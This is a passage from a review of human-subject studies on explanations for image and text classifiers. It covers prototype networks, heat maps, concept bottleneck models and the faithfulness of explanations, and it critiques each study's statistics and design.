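BagNet also produces heat maps, but it is a self-explaining model. It collects evidence for each category from small regions of the image and adds it up:

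$$f_c=\sum_r e_c(r)$$

Here $e_c(r)$ is the evidence for category $c$ in region $r$. The heat map for a category displays these values, and BagNet predicts the category with the highest total. The heat map shows where the evidence came from, but not why a region counted as evidence.

ProtoPNet compares regions of the image with prototypes, in this case small patches of training photographs. A neural network first turns each region into a vector $z$. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, give the score for a prototype $p$ as

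$$s(p)=\max_{z}\,\log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Only the closest region counts. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a region that matches the prototype exactly scores 9.2, while one at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. ProtoPNet then predicts the category with the highest weighted sum of scores. The version for birds has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. The full explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes, the photographs they come from, heat maps, similarity scores and weights.

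ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step it checks whether the image contains a certain prototype, and the result determines which prototype it checks for next or, at the last step, which species it predicts. The tree for birds has 511 decision points, and a single image passes through up to ten of them.

### The agreement and distinction tasks

In the agreement task, people saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the right one. Kim and colleagues treat the distinction task as the main one. Someone who believes every explanation will accept all the right predictions in the agreement task, but must still choose among four explanations in the distinction task.

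Kim and colleagues hid the names of the categories because anyone shown a photograph of a zebra could choose between "zebra", "horse", "tiger" and "panda" without looking at the explanations. They also used bird species that laypeople can rarely tell apart. SelfExplain's judges, in contrast, saw the labels.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and most knew little about machine learning. Each study tested one method on one task, so nobody compared the methods directly.

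### A different winner on each task

The table shows the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference (points) | Right option picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% |
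| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. People can find an explanation convincing, and they rarely look for reasons to reject it.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this the explanations caused, because Kim and colleagues compared the results with chance, not with a group that saw no explanations. They left out such a group because people without category names or explanations would have nothing to go on. That is a good reason in the distinction task, where the group could only guess. But in the agreement task, people might call most predictions right because they expect computers to be right, and a group without explanations would have shown how often they do so. The results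 do show that the explanations didn't help people spot wrong predictions, since GradCAM users accepted these almost as often as right ones.

GradCAM users were the worst at spotting wrong predictions in the agreement task but the best in the distinction task, where they scored 16.7 points higher than ProtoPNet users. The 95% margin of error on that difference, estimated from the spread of individual scores, is about 12.5 points. In the agreement task, ProtoPNet users accepted 13.6 points fewer wrong predictions than GradCAM users, with a margin of about 12 points. Both differences are probably real, but the second is only slightly larger than its margin of error and is one of six possible comparisons between methods, which makes a chance result more likely.

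Kim and colleagues also asked users of GradCAM and BagNet which of the four options the model had chosen, and the answers help to explain the reversal. When the model is right, its choice is also the correct answer, so a person can do well in the distinction task just by recognising that choice. GradCAM users recognised it 69.2% of the time on these photographs. When the model was wrong, they still recognised its choice 53.6% of the time, but found the right species only 26.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing. GradCAM's heat maps seem to show people which answer the model chose, but not whether it is right.

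BagNet users identified the model's choice only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, although they just had to find the reddest of four heat maps. The maps for the leading categories evidently looked too similar for people to add up by eye, so it helped them little that these maps determine BagNet's predictions.

On ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of everyday things, people accepted 55.2% of wrong predictions with GradCAM and 64.4% with BagNet, the reverse of their order on birds. The difference is not statistically significant on either birds or ImageNet, so the agreement task does not show which method is better. In the distinction task, GradCAM scored higher than BagNet on ImageNet (51.2% against 38.4%), as it had on birds. When Kim and colleagues told people what the ImageNet photographs showed, scores fell slightly for both methods. The researchers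 suspect that people then preferred the heat map that best covered the named object.

### When the model sees a resemblance and people don't

Prototype explanations rely on people agreeing that one patch looks like another. Kim and colleagues had people rate the similarity of the matched patches and found that the models' own similarity scores did not predict these ratings. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship, was 0.06 for ProtoTree. For ProtoPNet, it was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither significantly different from zero.

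This is less surprising given ProtoPNet's formula, which measures distance between vectors inside the network. Training arranges those vectors to separate species, not to match human vision. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, describes the problem as unresolved. It reproduces an example from HIVE in which ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to patches that people may see as unrelated.

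Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, confirmed the gap with a different method. They object that people interpret HIVE's rating scales differently, and that its rectangles around the patches often include areas the model did not use. They outlined the active area more precisely and asked people whether one, both or neither of two pairs of patches matched. People accepted only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches and 35.0% of ProtoTree's. TesNet had the highest rate of the six prototype models, at 43.0%.

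In a separate test, people judged that ProtoTree's patches showed a relevant part of the object 89.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for ProtoPNet's. People may therefore understand what a ProtoTree patch shows but still not see it in the new photograph.

Davoodi and colleagues also asked people which category the model had predicted. People answered correctly 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, compared with 54.5% in HIVE. The researchers showed each prototype's category number and a percentage for how strongly it matched, and told people that the model picks the category with the most frequent and most similar prototypes. People could follow that rule without examining the patches, much as Proto-lm's users could copy the labels beside its examples. The researchers also kept only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes gave the same answer as the full model.

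Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for hiding these scores and splitting the prototypes up by category, because neither matches how many of these models reach a decision. The criticism is fair, since without the scores people had to judge by eye what the model calculates. But the high result shows only that people can do the final addition, not that the resemblances make sense to them. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found a similar contrast in a study of 15 people. Given ten categories to choose from, participants guessed the right one from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time, but they found only 27% of those prototypes fully useful for identifying it.

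### What people thought of their own understanding

HIVE includes ratings as well as tests. Participants rated their understanding of the method three times, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average was 3.7 after they read the introduction, 3.8 after the task, and 3.5 after they learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better. The drop is small, but most rating studies end before participants could find out that they were mistaken, because the tasks have no right answers.

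Kim and colleagues also asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. On average, they wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for medium-risk uses such as automatic grocery checkouts, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. The question was hypothetical, and participants had nothing to lose by switching models. But if participants acted on their answers, they would accept a car that makes more mistakes in order to get explanations, even though the explanations had hardly helped them notice mistakes in the study.

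Prototype explanations also did well in a survey described in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), in which people looked at up to six explanations of an animal photograph and chose up to two as the best. ProtoPNet, a prototype method, won for most animals, most clearly for the zebra, panda and tiger. The researchers argue from this survey that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not enough for this kind of evaluation.

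### Simplified interfaces and later tests

Kim and colleagues name two main limits. Fifty people per study is a small sample, and the tasks are far from real use, where a bird expert might choose between several tools for identifying species. They also built a separate interface for each method. After trials, they simplified the explanations of the two prototype models, reporting that participants had found ProtoTree's full tree overwhelming.

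For ProtoPNet, HIVE showed people the matched patches but removed most of the technical detail. For ProtoTree, it showed the model's path through the tree up to the last two decisions. In the distinction task, people made those two decisions themselves, which led them to one of four species. This was quite different from choosing between four GradCAM heat maps. ProtoTree's low score was not due to unfamiliarity with decision trees, since people answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example correctly, but the difference in task may have contributed.

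The interface may also have helped ProtoPNet in the agreement task. Participants had to rate the similarity of each match, which made them examine the explanation closely. They took 13.6 minutes on average to complete the study, compared with 6.9 minutes for GradCAM participants.

One later method separates prototypes from the models built to use them. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, add prototypes to an ordinary classifier that somebody has already trained. The classifier's last step multiplies a vector of image features $v$ by a matrix of weights $A$. EPIC transforms the features with an invertible matrix $U$, which it trains so that each transformed feature corresponds to a clearer visual pattern, and then adjusts the weights to cancel the change:

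$$(AU^{-1})(Uv)=Av$$

EPIC leaves the predictions unchanged and shows the reader training images that strongly activate each new feature. It is therefore a post-hoc method, but it gives the kind of explanation usually found in self-explaining models.

Borycki and colleagues gave a version of the agreement task to 60 people for each set of photographs. On birds, people accepted 61.1% of correct predictions and 70.6% of wrong ones, so the explanations did not help them tell the two apart. On ImageNet, they accepted 63.7% of correct predictions and 55.3% of wrong ones. In a second task, people saw explanations for the model's two leading categories and had to identify which one it chose. They were right 55.0% of the time on birds and 56.8% on ImageNet. Both results are statistically better than the 50% expected from guessing, but people still answered wrongly more than 40% of the time.

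Researchers still use HIVE's tasks. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a pilot in which 33 people did both tasks on birds, with GradCAM and three models that explain predictions by parts of the image. Each person saw all four methods, but each method received only 99 answers per task. Even if all the answers were independent, a difference between two methods would need to be about 14 points to stand out from chance.

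Prototypes did help people anticipate when a driving program would fail in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The study compared two groups of 25 people watching the program drive in a car-racing game, one with prototypes and one without explanations. The prototypes did not raise people's overall confidence in the program. Designers of explanations should want this result, which a confidence rating would have missed. Because one group saw no explanations, the benefit is also easier to attribute to the prototypes than any result in HIVE.

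### Prototypes in front of doctors

HIVE's participants were laypeople judging birds, so its results might not apply to experts working in their own field. But two studies with clinicians suggest that expertise does not remove the problem.

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested six radiologists on 36 images of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Their self-explaining model, Proto-Caps, estimates attributes that radiologists use, such as how round a nodule is and how sharp its edge is, and shows a typical example of each. The radiologists saw only the model's prediction for 12 nodules, the prediction with attribute scores for another 12, and the prediction with scores and example images for the remaining 12. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the nodules in each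 group.

The radiologists' diagnoses improved with longer explanations when the model was right, but were worst with the fullest explanations when it was wrong. Their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise with the amount of explanation, while their confidence in right predictions hardly changed. This narrowed the difference in confidence between right and wrong predictions, which doctors need explanations to widen.

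The evidence is thin because each condition produced only 36 judgements of wrong predictions, with six radiologists each judging six. The three conditions also used different nodules, so harder cases could explain some of the pattern. The radiologists saw only a flat image, without the scrolling and contrast controls they normally use, and Gallée and colleagues suspect that this made them easier to persuade. Five of the six thought the attribute scores had helped them judge whether a nodule was malignant, so asking for their opinions would not have revealed the harm.

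In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) adapted ProtoPNet to estimate a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, judged 65 images in three stages, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with its prototypes and heat maps as well. Their average error fell significantly with the estimate, from 23.5 days to 15.7. It fell to 14.3 days with the explanations, but this further improvement was not significant.

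Six of the ten clinicians made smaller errors with explanations than with the estimate alone, by up to 7.1 days, and four made larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. A test on these ten changes gives a p-value of about 0.35, and the average effect could plausibly be anywhere from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7. One clinician complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", and HIVE found a similar mismatch with birds. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve (a correlation of −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and change in error). That is more encouraging than Hase and Bansal's finding on ratings, but it comes from only ten people.

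To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues calculated how far each clinician moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

A clinician who first estimates 150 days, sees the model's estimate of 170 and settles on 163 has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate, a weight of 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 before clinicians saw explanations. It was 0.71 with explanations, which was not a statistically significant change. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, also not significant, while the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly but significantly. Practice could account for the extra confidence, because they had already seen the same images twice.

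They also used a stricter test, which counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved towards the model when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it wasn't. By this test, 65.8% of decisions were appropriate without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference.

Other medical studies leave out wrong predictions. Seven final-year medical students evaluated *ProtoSSL* (2026), a prototype model for heart recordings, only on cases it had predicted correctly. They judged whether prototypes were good examples of a diagnosis and whether the matches were convincing. Using only correct predictions keeps the model's accuracy from influencing the ratings, but it also means the study could not detect the problem that Gallée and colleagues observed. Tests of faithfulness are also rare. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen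 and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging in detail. Only 26 explained predictions with image parts or past cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

### Can automatic scores replace people?

Studies with people are slow, so many researchers evaluate heat maps with formulas instead. Some of these measure localisation, or how well the highlighted area matches the object in the picture. A heat map can cover a bird perfectly even when the model has named the wrong species. Kim and colleagues compared three localisation measures with their GradCAM results. In the agreement task, the correlation with people's confidence in a prediction was close to zero, and in the distinction task they found no meaningful link with people's choices.

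*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) widened the comparison to seven automatic measures and three post-hoc methods: GradCAM, LIME and Guided Backprop. The researchers divided 166 technology graduates into three groups, one per method. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs from one category with their heat maps, estimated the percentage of that category the classifier gets right, and then predicted whether it would classify six more photographs correctly.

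| Kind of evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust questionnaires | No significant differences |
| Estimating the classifier's accuracy | GradCAM best: off by 18.1 points on average, against 20.3 for Guided Backprop and 21.3 for LIME |
| Predicting single classifications | GradCAM best: 37% wrong, against 39% for Guided Backprop and 40% for LIME (only the difference from LIME is significant) |
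| Automatic measures | Guided Backprop best on four of seven |

Each kind of evaluation would thus have led to a different conclusion. The questionnaires were not crude, since the satisfaction score came from the eight statements developed by Hoffman and colleagues. GradCAM's advantage was modest. The experiment also had no group without heat maps, so it shows that GradCAM helped more than the other methods, but not that any of them helped.

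Kares and colleagues then checked whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy better in rounds where the heat maps had better automatic scores. With two of the three methods, people did better when the heat maps scored better on either of two measures. One was deletion, which blacks out the most important pixels first and records how far the prediction's probability falls. The other was the share of the heat map's intensity that falls on the object, one of the measures that had failed to predict people's responses in HIVE. On several other measures, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, people made worse estimates with Guided Backprop and LIME when the heat maps were more concise.

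These links are weaker evidence than their p-values imply, because the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between the categories, of which there were only 12. Anything unusual about a category affects everyone's answers in that round. For instance, if ostriches are easy to outline and the classifier nearly always recognises them, good heat maps and good estimates will occur together even if nobody learns anything from the maps.

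## Concept bottleneck models as decision aids: two experiments from 2026

People in the HIVE studies could only decide whether to believe an explanation, whereas users of a concept bottleneck model can also correct it. If the model marks a bird's chest as having no stripes and the user can see stripes, the user can correct this and see whether the prediction changes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps people make decisions, with 363 people judging emails and 342 judging sparrows. In both experiments, people who saw the model's concepts were more accurate than people who worked alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the model's prediction.

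### How the model uses concepts

A concept bottleneck model consists of an encoder $g$, which scores each named concept in the input $x$, and a predictor $f$, which computes the label from those scores alone:

$$\hat y=f(g(x))$$

Early versions from around 2009 soon fell behind ordinary neural networks in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed that the gap could be small. With 112 concepts for photographs of 200 bird species, their best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. With ten concepts for knee X-rays, such as bone spurs, their best bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly more accurately than an ordinary network.

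Developers need training examples with labels for the concepts as well as for the category. They can train the encoder and the predictor separately, or train both at once by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_Y+\lambda\sum_j\mathcal{L}_{C_j}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_Y$ penalises wrong predictions and $\mathcal{L}_{C_j}$ penalises wrong scores for concept $j$. A small $\lambda$ favours accurate predictions over accurate concepts. When Koh and colleagues made it very small, the X-ray model's scores no longer matched their names well, and replacing them with the true values made its predictions slightly worse.

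The post-hoc alternative to a concept bottleneck model is to look for the same concepts inside an ordinary network after training. Simple classifiers that took such a network's internal activations as input got about 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

In simulation, correcting two of the X-ray model's ten concept scores reduced its typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But the corrections came from the dataset's annotations, not from users. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their bird results assume experts who never misidentify a concept, and that showing a real benefit for doctors would require studies with people.

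### Correcting a striped chest

The sparrow model in the 2026 experiments distinguishes two similar species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. It uses six concepts, three typical of each species. The encoder gives each concept a score $c_j$ between −1 (absent) and 1 (present), and the predictor multiplies it by a learned weight $w_j$:

$$P(\text{Savannah})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_j w_jc_j}}$$

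The model predicts "Savannah" if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose the encoder misses the stripes on a Savannah sparrow. The weights and scores below are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Plain sides | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
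| Crested head | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| White throat | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Striped chest | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | −0.5 | 1.1 |

The first total gives a 38% probability of "Savannah", so the model predicts "Le Conte's". When the user clicks on "striped chest", its score becomes 1, the probability rises to 75%, and the prediction changes to "Savannah".

The user sees only six boxes, blue for "detected" or grey for "not detected", and not these numbers. If the original score for the striped chest had been −0.05 instead of −0.6, the boxes would have looked the same, but the model would have predicted "Savannah" without any correction. The boxes therefore don't fully explain the prediction, even though it depends only on the concept scores. The instructions warned participants that the same boxes could accompany different predictions.

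Bogani and colleagues also renamed several concepts to make them easier to understand, but some of the new names are misleading. The encoder had learned "crested head" from annotations of a brown crown, and "warm-coloured eyebrow" from annotations of the nape (the back of the neck). The instructions defined a crested head as one with a tuft of raised feathers, so a participant who looked for a tuft and corrected that box was changing a score that the encoder had learned from annotations of a brown crown.

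### Accuracy with four levels of support

Bogani and colleagues recruited people online and assigned each to one of four levels of support. In the first experiment, participants decided whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate. The model's concepts for emails included "time pressure" and "reply request". The researchers removed the senders' addresses and replaced names with placeholders so that participants could not rely on clues the model's concepts did not cover. In the second experiment, participants identified sparrows.

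Every participant judged ten items and never learned whether their answers were right. The model was right about eight of the ten, so anyone who always copied it would have scored 80%.

| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

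All three kinds of support were significantly better than none on emails, but only the two kinds with concepts were significantly better on sparrows. The three supported groups did not differ significantly from one another in either experiment, so these results do not show that concepts helped more than the label alone. On sparrows, the difference between changeable concepts and the label alone was four percentage points (p = 0.637 after correction for multiple comparisons). The data are compatible with odds of a correct answer anywhere from about 7% lower to twice as high with changeable concepts than with the label alone, so a useful advantage remains possible.

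All three supported groups saw predictions from the same model. This is a considerable strength, because differences between these groups cannot come from differences in model accuracy, as they could in the SelfExplain comparison. But the instructions for the groups with concepts also listed the six features and which species or type of email each one indicated. The other groups did not get this list, although everyone in the sparrow experiment saw three example photographs of each species. A person who has just read that Savannah sparrows have striped chests can identify more of them without learning anything about the model. Giving every group the list would have separated its effect from the effect of seeing the model's concepts.

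### When the model was wrong

Bogani and colleagues also found that, on the two emails the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). This is the best evidence in the email experiment that concepts help people resist the model's mistakes. However, people with no support did about as well as those with fixed concepts, so the concepts may have offset the influence of a wrong label without improving on unaided judgement. People who could change the concepts saw the same information but did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

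The sparrow experiment did not repeat this result. The reported averages imply that people without support were right about 70% of the time on the photographs the model misclassified, compared with 50% to 55% for people who saw the label alone or with fixed concepts. People who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the gap between no support and fixed concepts came close (p = 0.058). As with the radiologists tested by Gallée and colleagues, explanations may have helped people accept right predictions without helping them reject wrong ones.

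### Who used the controls

Participants who could change the concepts did so an average of 6.87 times over ten emails and 9.62 times over ten sparrows. They were more likely to change mistaken concepts than correct ones. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that disagreed with the annotations and 5% of those that agreed. For emails, they changed 22% and 9%.

About a third of the people who had the controls never changed anything (31 of 87 in the email experiment and 30 of 86 in the sparrow experiment). The rest corrected only about a third of the wrong concepts in the email experiment and about half in the sparrow experiment.

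Participants were right about sparrows in 88% of the trials in which they changed a concept and 79% of those in which they did not (p < 0.001). For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues suggest that the email concepts were too subjective. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow labels but only 74% of the email labels.

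Their supplementary results point to another reason. The sparrow predictor classified all 59 test photographs correctly when it used the true concepts from the dataset, compared with 81.4% when it used the encoder's concepts, so correcting the concepts could fix every mistake. The email predictor reached about 93% with the true concepts and 92.3% with the encoder's. Even perfect corrections would therefore have increased the number of correctly classified emails only slightly, however clearly the researchers had defined the concepts.

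The sparrow result does not prove that clicking improved people's answers. Participants chose when to click, and someone who examines a bird closely is more likely both to notice a missing stripe and to identify the species. A stronger test would randomly switch the controls on or off for each photograph.

### The problem with leaving out people who never clicked

The main evidence that adjustable concepts are better than a label alone comes from an analysis that excluded participants who never used the controls. In the sparrow experiment, excluding them raised the interactive group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

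This comparison is unfair to the label-only group because only the other group had members removed. People who explore an optional control are probably more motivated, and the label-only group must have included some who would have ignored the controls if given them. Judging from the averages, the 30 people left out were right about 77% of the time, so removing them raised their group's score. Medical researchers avoid this problem by comparing everyone assigned to a drug with everyone assigned to the alternative, whether or not they took it. The same approach here gives 83% against 79%, which is not a significant difference.

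Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have contributed, but argue that it cannot explain the whole result because leaving out the same kind of people did not produce a comparable improvement on emails. But their tables show that the interactive group's odds of a correct answer rose after the exclusion in both experiments, from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people with no support on emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times on sparrows. The increase on emails was smaller but not negligible, and self-selection would produce this pattern even though changing concepts brought no measurable benefit there.

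Another exclusion may have made the benefit of concepts look smaller. In the sparrow experiment, the researchers excluded 196 of the 551 people recruited because they failed an attention check. Of these, 130 were in the group without support, 38 in the label-only group, 19 in the group with fixed concepts and 9 in the interactive group. Because the check removed more people from the first two groups, those who remained in them were probably more careful than the participants in the concept groups.

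### Trust and confidence

After the task, the supported groups rated eight statements about trust, adapted from Hoffman and colleagues. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment (p = 0.187 for emails and 0.076 for sparrows).

After the researchers excluded people who never used the controls, the groups differed in their agreement with the statement "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user." On a seven-point scale, the interactive group's median was 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 for people who saw only the label. Bogani and colleagues suggest that working with the concepts may have reduced trust. Low trust may also have led people to use the controls, since those who already doubt a model have more reason to check and correct it. Lower agreement is not necessarily bad, because the model made mistakes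 and the label-only group could see less of what went wrong.

An exploratory analysis of the sparrow experiment examined what people did rather than what they said. When the model's prediction was right, people who could not change its concepts tended to reject the prediction more often if more of the concepts were wrong, but people who could change them showed no such tendency. The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.042), but neither was clear on its own, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts. If the effect is real, a likely reason is that people who correct a concept and see the prediction stay the same learn that the mistake did not matter.

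Confidence rose only on sparrows, where the interactive group had a median of 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3 for people without support. Among people who saw the model's prediction, confidence did not differ significantly between the groups with and without concepts.

### Three proposed conditions

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and when people use the controls. Participants were more certain about emails than sparrows, giving the highest confidence rating to 25% of their email answers and 12% of their sparrow answers.

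These conditions are plausible, but the experiments did not test them separately. The email and sparrow tasks differ in familiarity, the clarity of the concepts, whether the input is text or a picture, and how much a correct set of concepts can improve the prediction. Any of these could account for the different results. To isolate the effect of clear concepts, for example, researchers could show two groups the same sparrows and give one group clear concepts and the other vague ones. The evidence for the third condition comes largely from the analysis that left out people who never clicked.

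### An earlier study with doctors and Blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues had already let people correct a concept bottleneck model in two smaller studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). In the first, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of these images. Everyone saw its prediction and concepts and could change the concepts with sliders. Half also saw heat maps.

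The doctors with heat maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those without. That is four more correct diagnoses out of 60, and the difference was not significant even in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction (p = 0.09). Doctors with maps changed concepts 11 times, compared with 82 times for those without. Furby and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have learned what they wanted to know about the model from the maps, but with only six doctors in each group, two who changed concepts unusually often could also produce this gap.

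In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack in eight groups of 13 with advice from a model. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide. One version of the model was 98.9% accurate on test data and the other 81.3%.

Players who saw fixed concepts chose better moves than those who saw only the advice (p = 0.042, again one-tailed). They scored 91.0% compared with 84.6% when the model was more accurate, and 81.4% compared with 78.1% when it was less accurate. Using the sliders brought no significant further improvement. Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them, an even lower share than in the 2026 experiments.

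People's changes generally made the concepts more accurate, except with the more accurate Blackjack model, but they mostly did not improve the models' predictions. Only the less accurate Blackjack model's predictions tended to improve. Simulated corrections by Koh and colleagues had suggested a much larger benefit. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weigh concepts differently from people. Many of the changes were also not corrections. In the dermatology study, the researchers classified 45 of 93 changes as adjustments by people who were unsure of a concept or wanted to see how the model would respond.

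They also treated agreement with the model as a sign of trust. Doctors agreed with its first prediction in 65.6% of the cases in which they changed concepts and 81.8% of the others. Because the model was 70% accurate, the researchers argue that changing concepts helped doctors trust it to the right degree. But a person can agree with a model 70% of the time and still agree in the wrong cases. Doctors may also have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the prediction.

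Ratings of explanation quality differed little between conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Blackjack players with the accurate model gave an average rating of 0.78 after seeing fixed concepts and 0.74 after seeing no explanation.

### Concepts and heat maps in the same study

The 2026 experiments compared concepts with a label alone, so they cannot show whether concepts are more useful than an attribution method. The label-only condition is still necessary, and Le and colleagues recommend the same comparison for prototypes in medicine, to test whether clinicians decide better with explanations than with predictions alone. A test of concepts against attribution would need another group that saw heat maps for the same model's predictions. Furby and colleagues included heat maps only alongside concepts, so their study does not show which is better alone.

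Another large study also leaves this question open, because it compared only post-hoc methods that explain a model through concepts. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 465 people study a model's predictions and then predict its output for new images. Their method was significantly more helpful than two others in two of three tasks.

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, compared heat maps with concept explanations directly, but only through ratings. Twenty-four trained annotators in India rated explanations from 20 methods on a five-point scale. The questions included whether the explanation could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, and whether it matched how the annotator would explain the prediction. Heat maps scored higher on all three than explanations from concept bottleneck models.

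This is the opposite of the SelfExplain result, in which judges preferred phrases to highlighted words. Part of the reason may be that a heat map can mark a whole dog in a photograph, while highlighting in text marks single words. People's preferences between formats may therefore not carry over from text to images.

The comparison also mixes self-explaining models with post-hoc methods on both sides. Three of the six concept methods applied a post-hoc technique, such as LIME or SHAP, to the concepts of a bottleneck model, while one of the 14 heat-map methods came from a self-explaining model. The heat maps and the concepts also explained different classifiers. The 633,000 ratings that Kazmierczak and colleagues collected reflect the preferences of only 24 annotators, who gave an average of over 26,000 ratings each. None of them had to make a decision using the explanations, and in the 2026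 experiments participants gave concepts and a bare label similar trust ratings even where the two may have affected decisions differently.

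## Whether people can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones

The students could not have known from what they saw that SelfExplain's predictions do not depend on the phrases they preferred. Other researchers have tested whether people notice unfaithful explanations. People sometimes trusted these explanations less when the researchers showed a faithfulness score, when the explanation was nonsense, or when feedback let them test it. But sensible-looking explanations could raise trust even when they had nothing to do with the model.

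### Why a rating cannot establish faithfulness

Suppose two classifiers both give the invented film review an 80% probability of being positive. The first relies on the word "joy". The second ignores "joy" and relies on "but", which happened to be common in the positive reviews it learned from. A heat map that highlights "joy" is faithful to the first classifier and unfaithful to the second. But readers see the same review, prediction and heat map in both cases, so they have no reason to rate the heat map differently.

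Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in 2020. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), their position is that researchers can evaluate faithfulness without human judgement but need it to evaluate plausibility.

Ratings may not be a reliable sign of faithfulness, even indirectly, because training that makes explanations look better does not always make them more faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares ways of training image classifiers so that their explanations point to the evidence people consider relevant. Two methods made gradient-based explanations more plausible but improved faithfulness less consistently. Another could make the classifier favour the object in the foreground while lowering the faithfulness score.

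Researchers cannot directly measure how faithful an explanation is to a trained model either. They estimate it with deletion and similar tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validity of such estimates an open problem. Several of the experiments below therefore use an invented model, so the researchers know how far each explanation is from the truth.

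### Students and doctors with a faithfulness score

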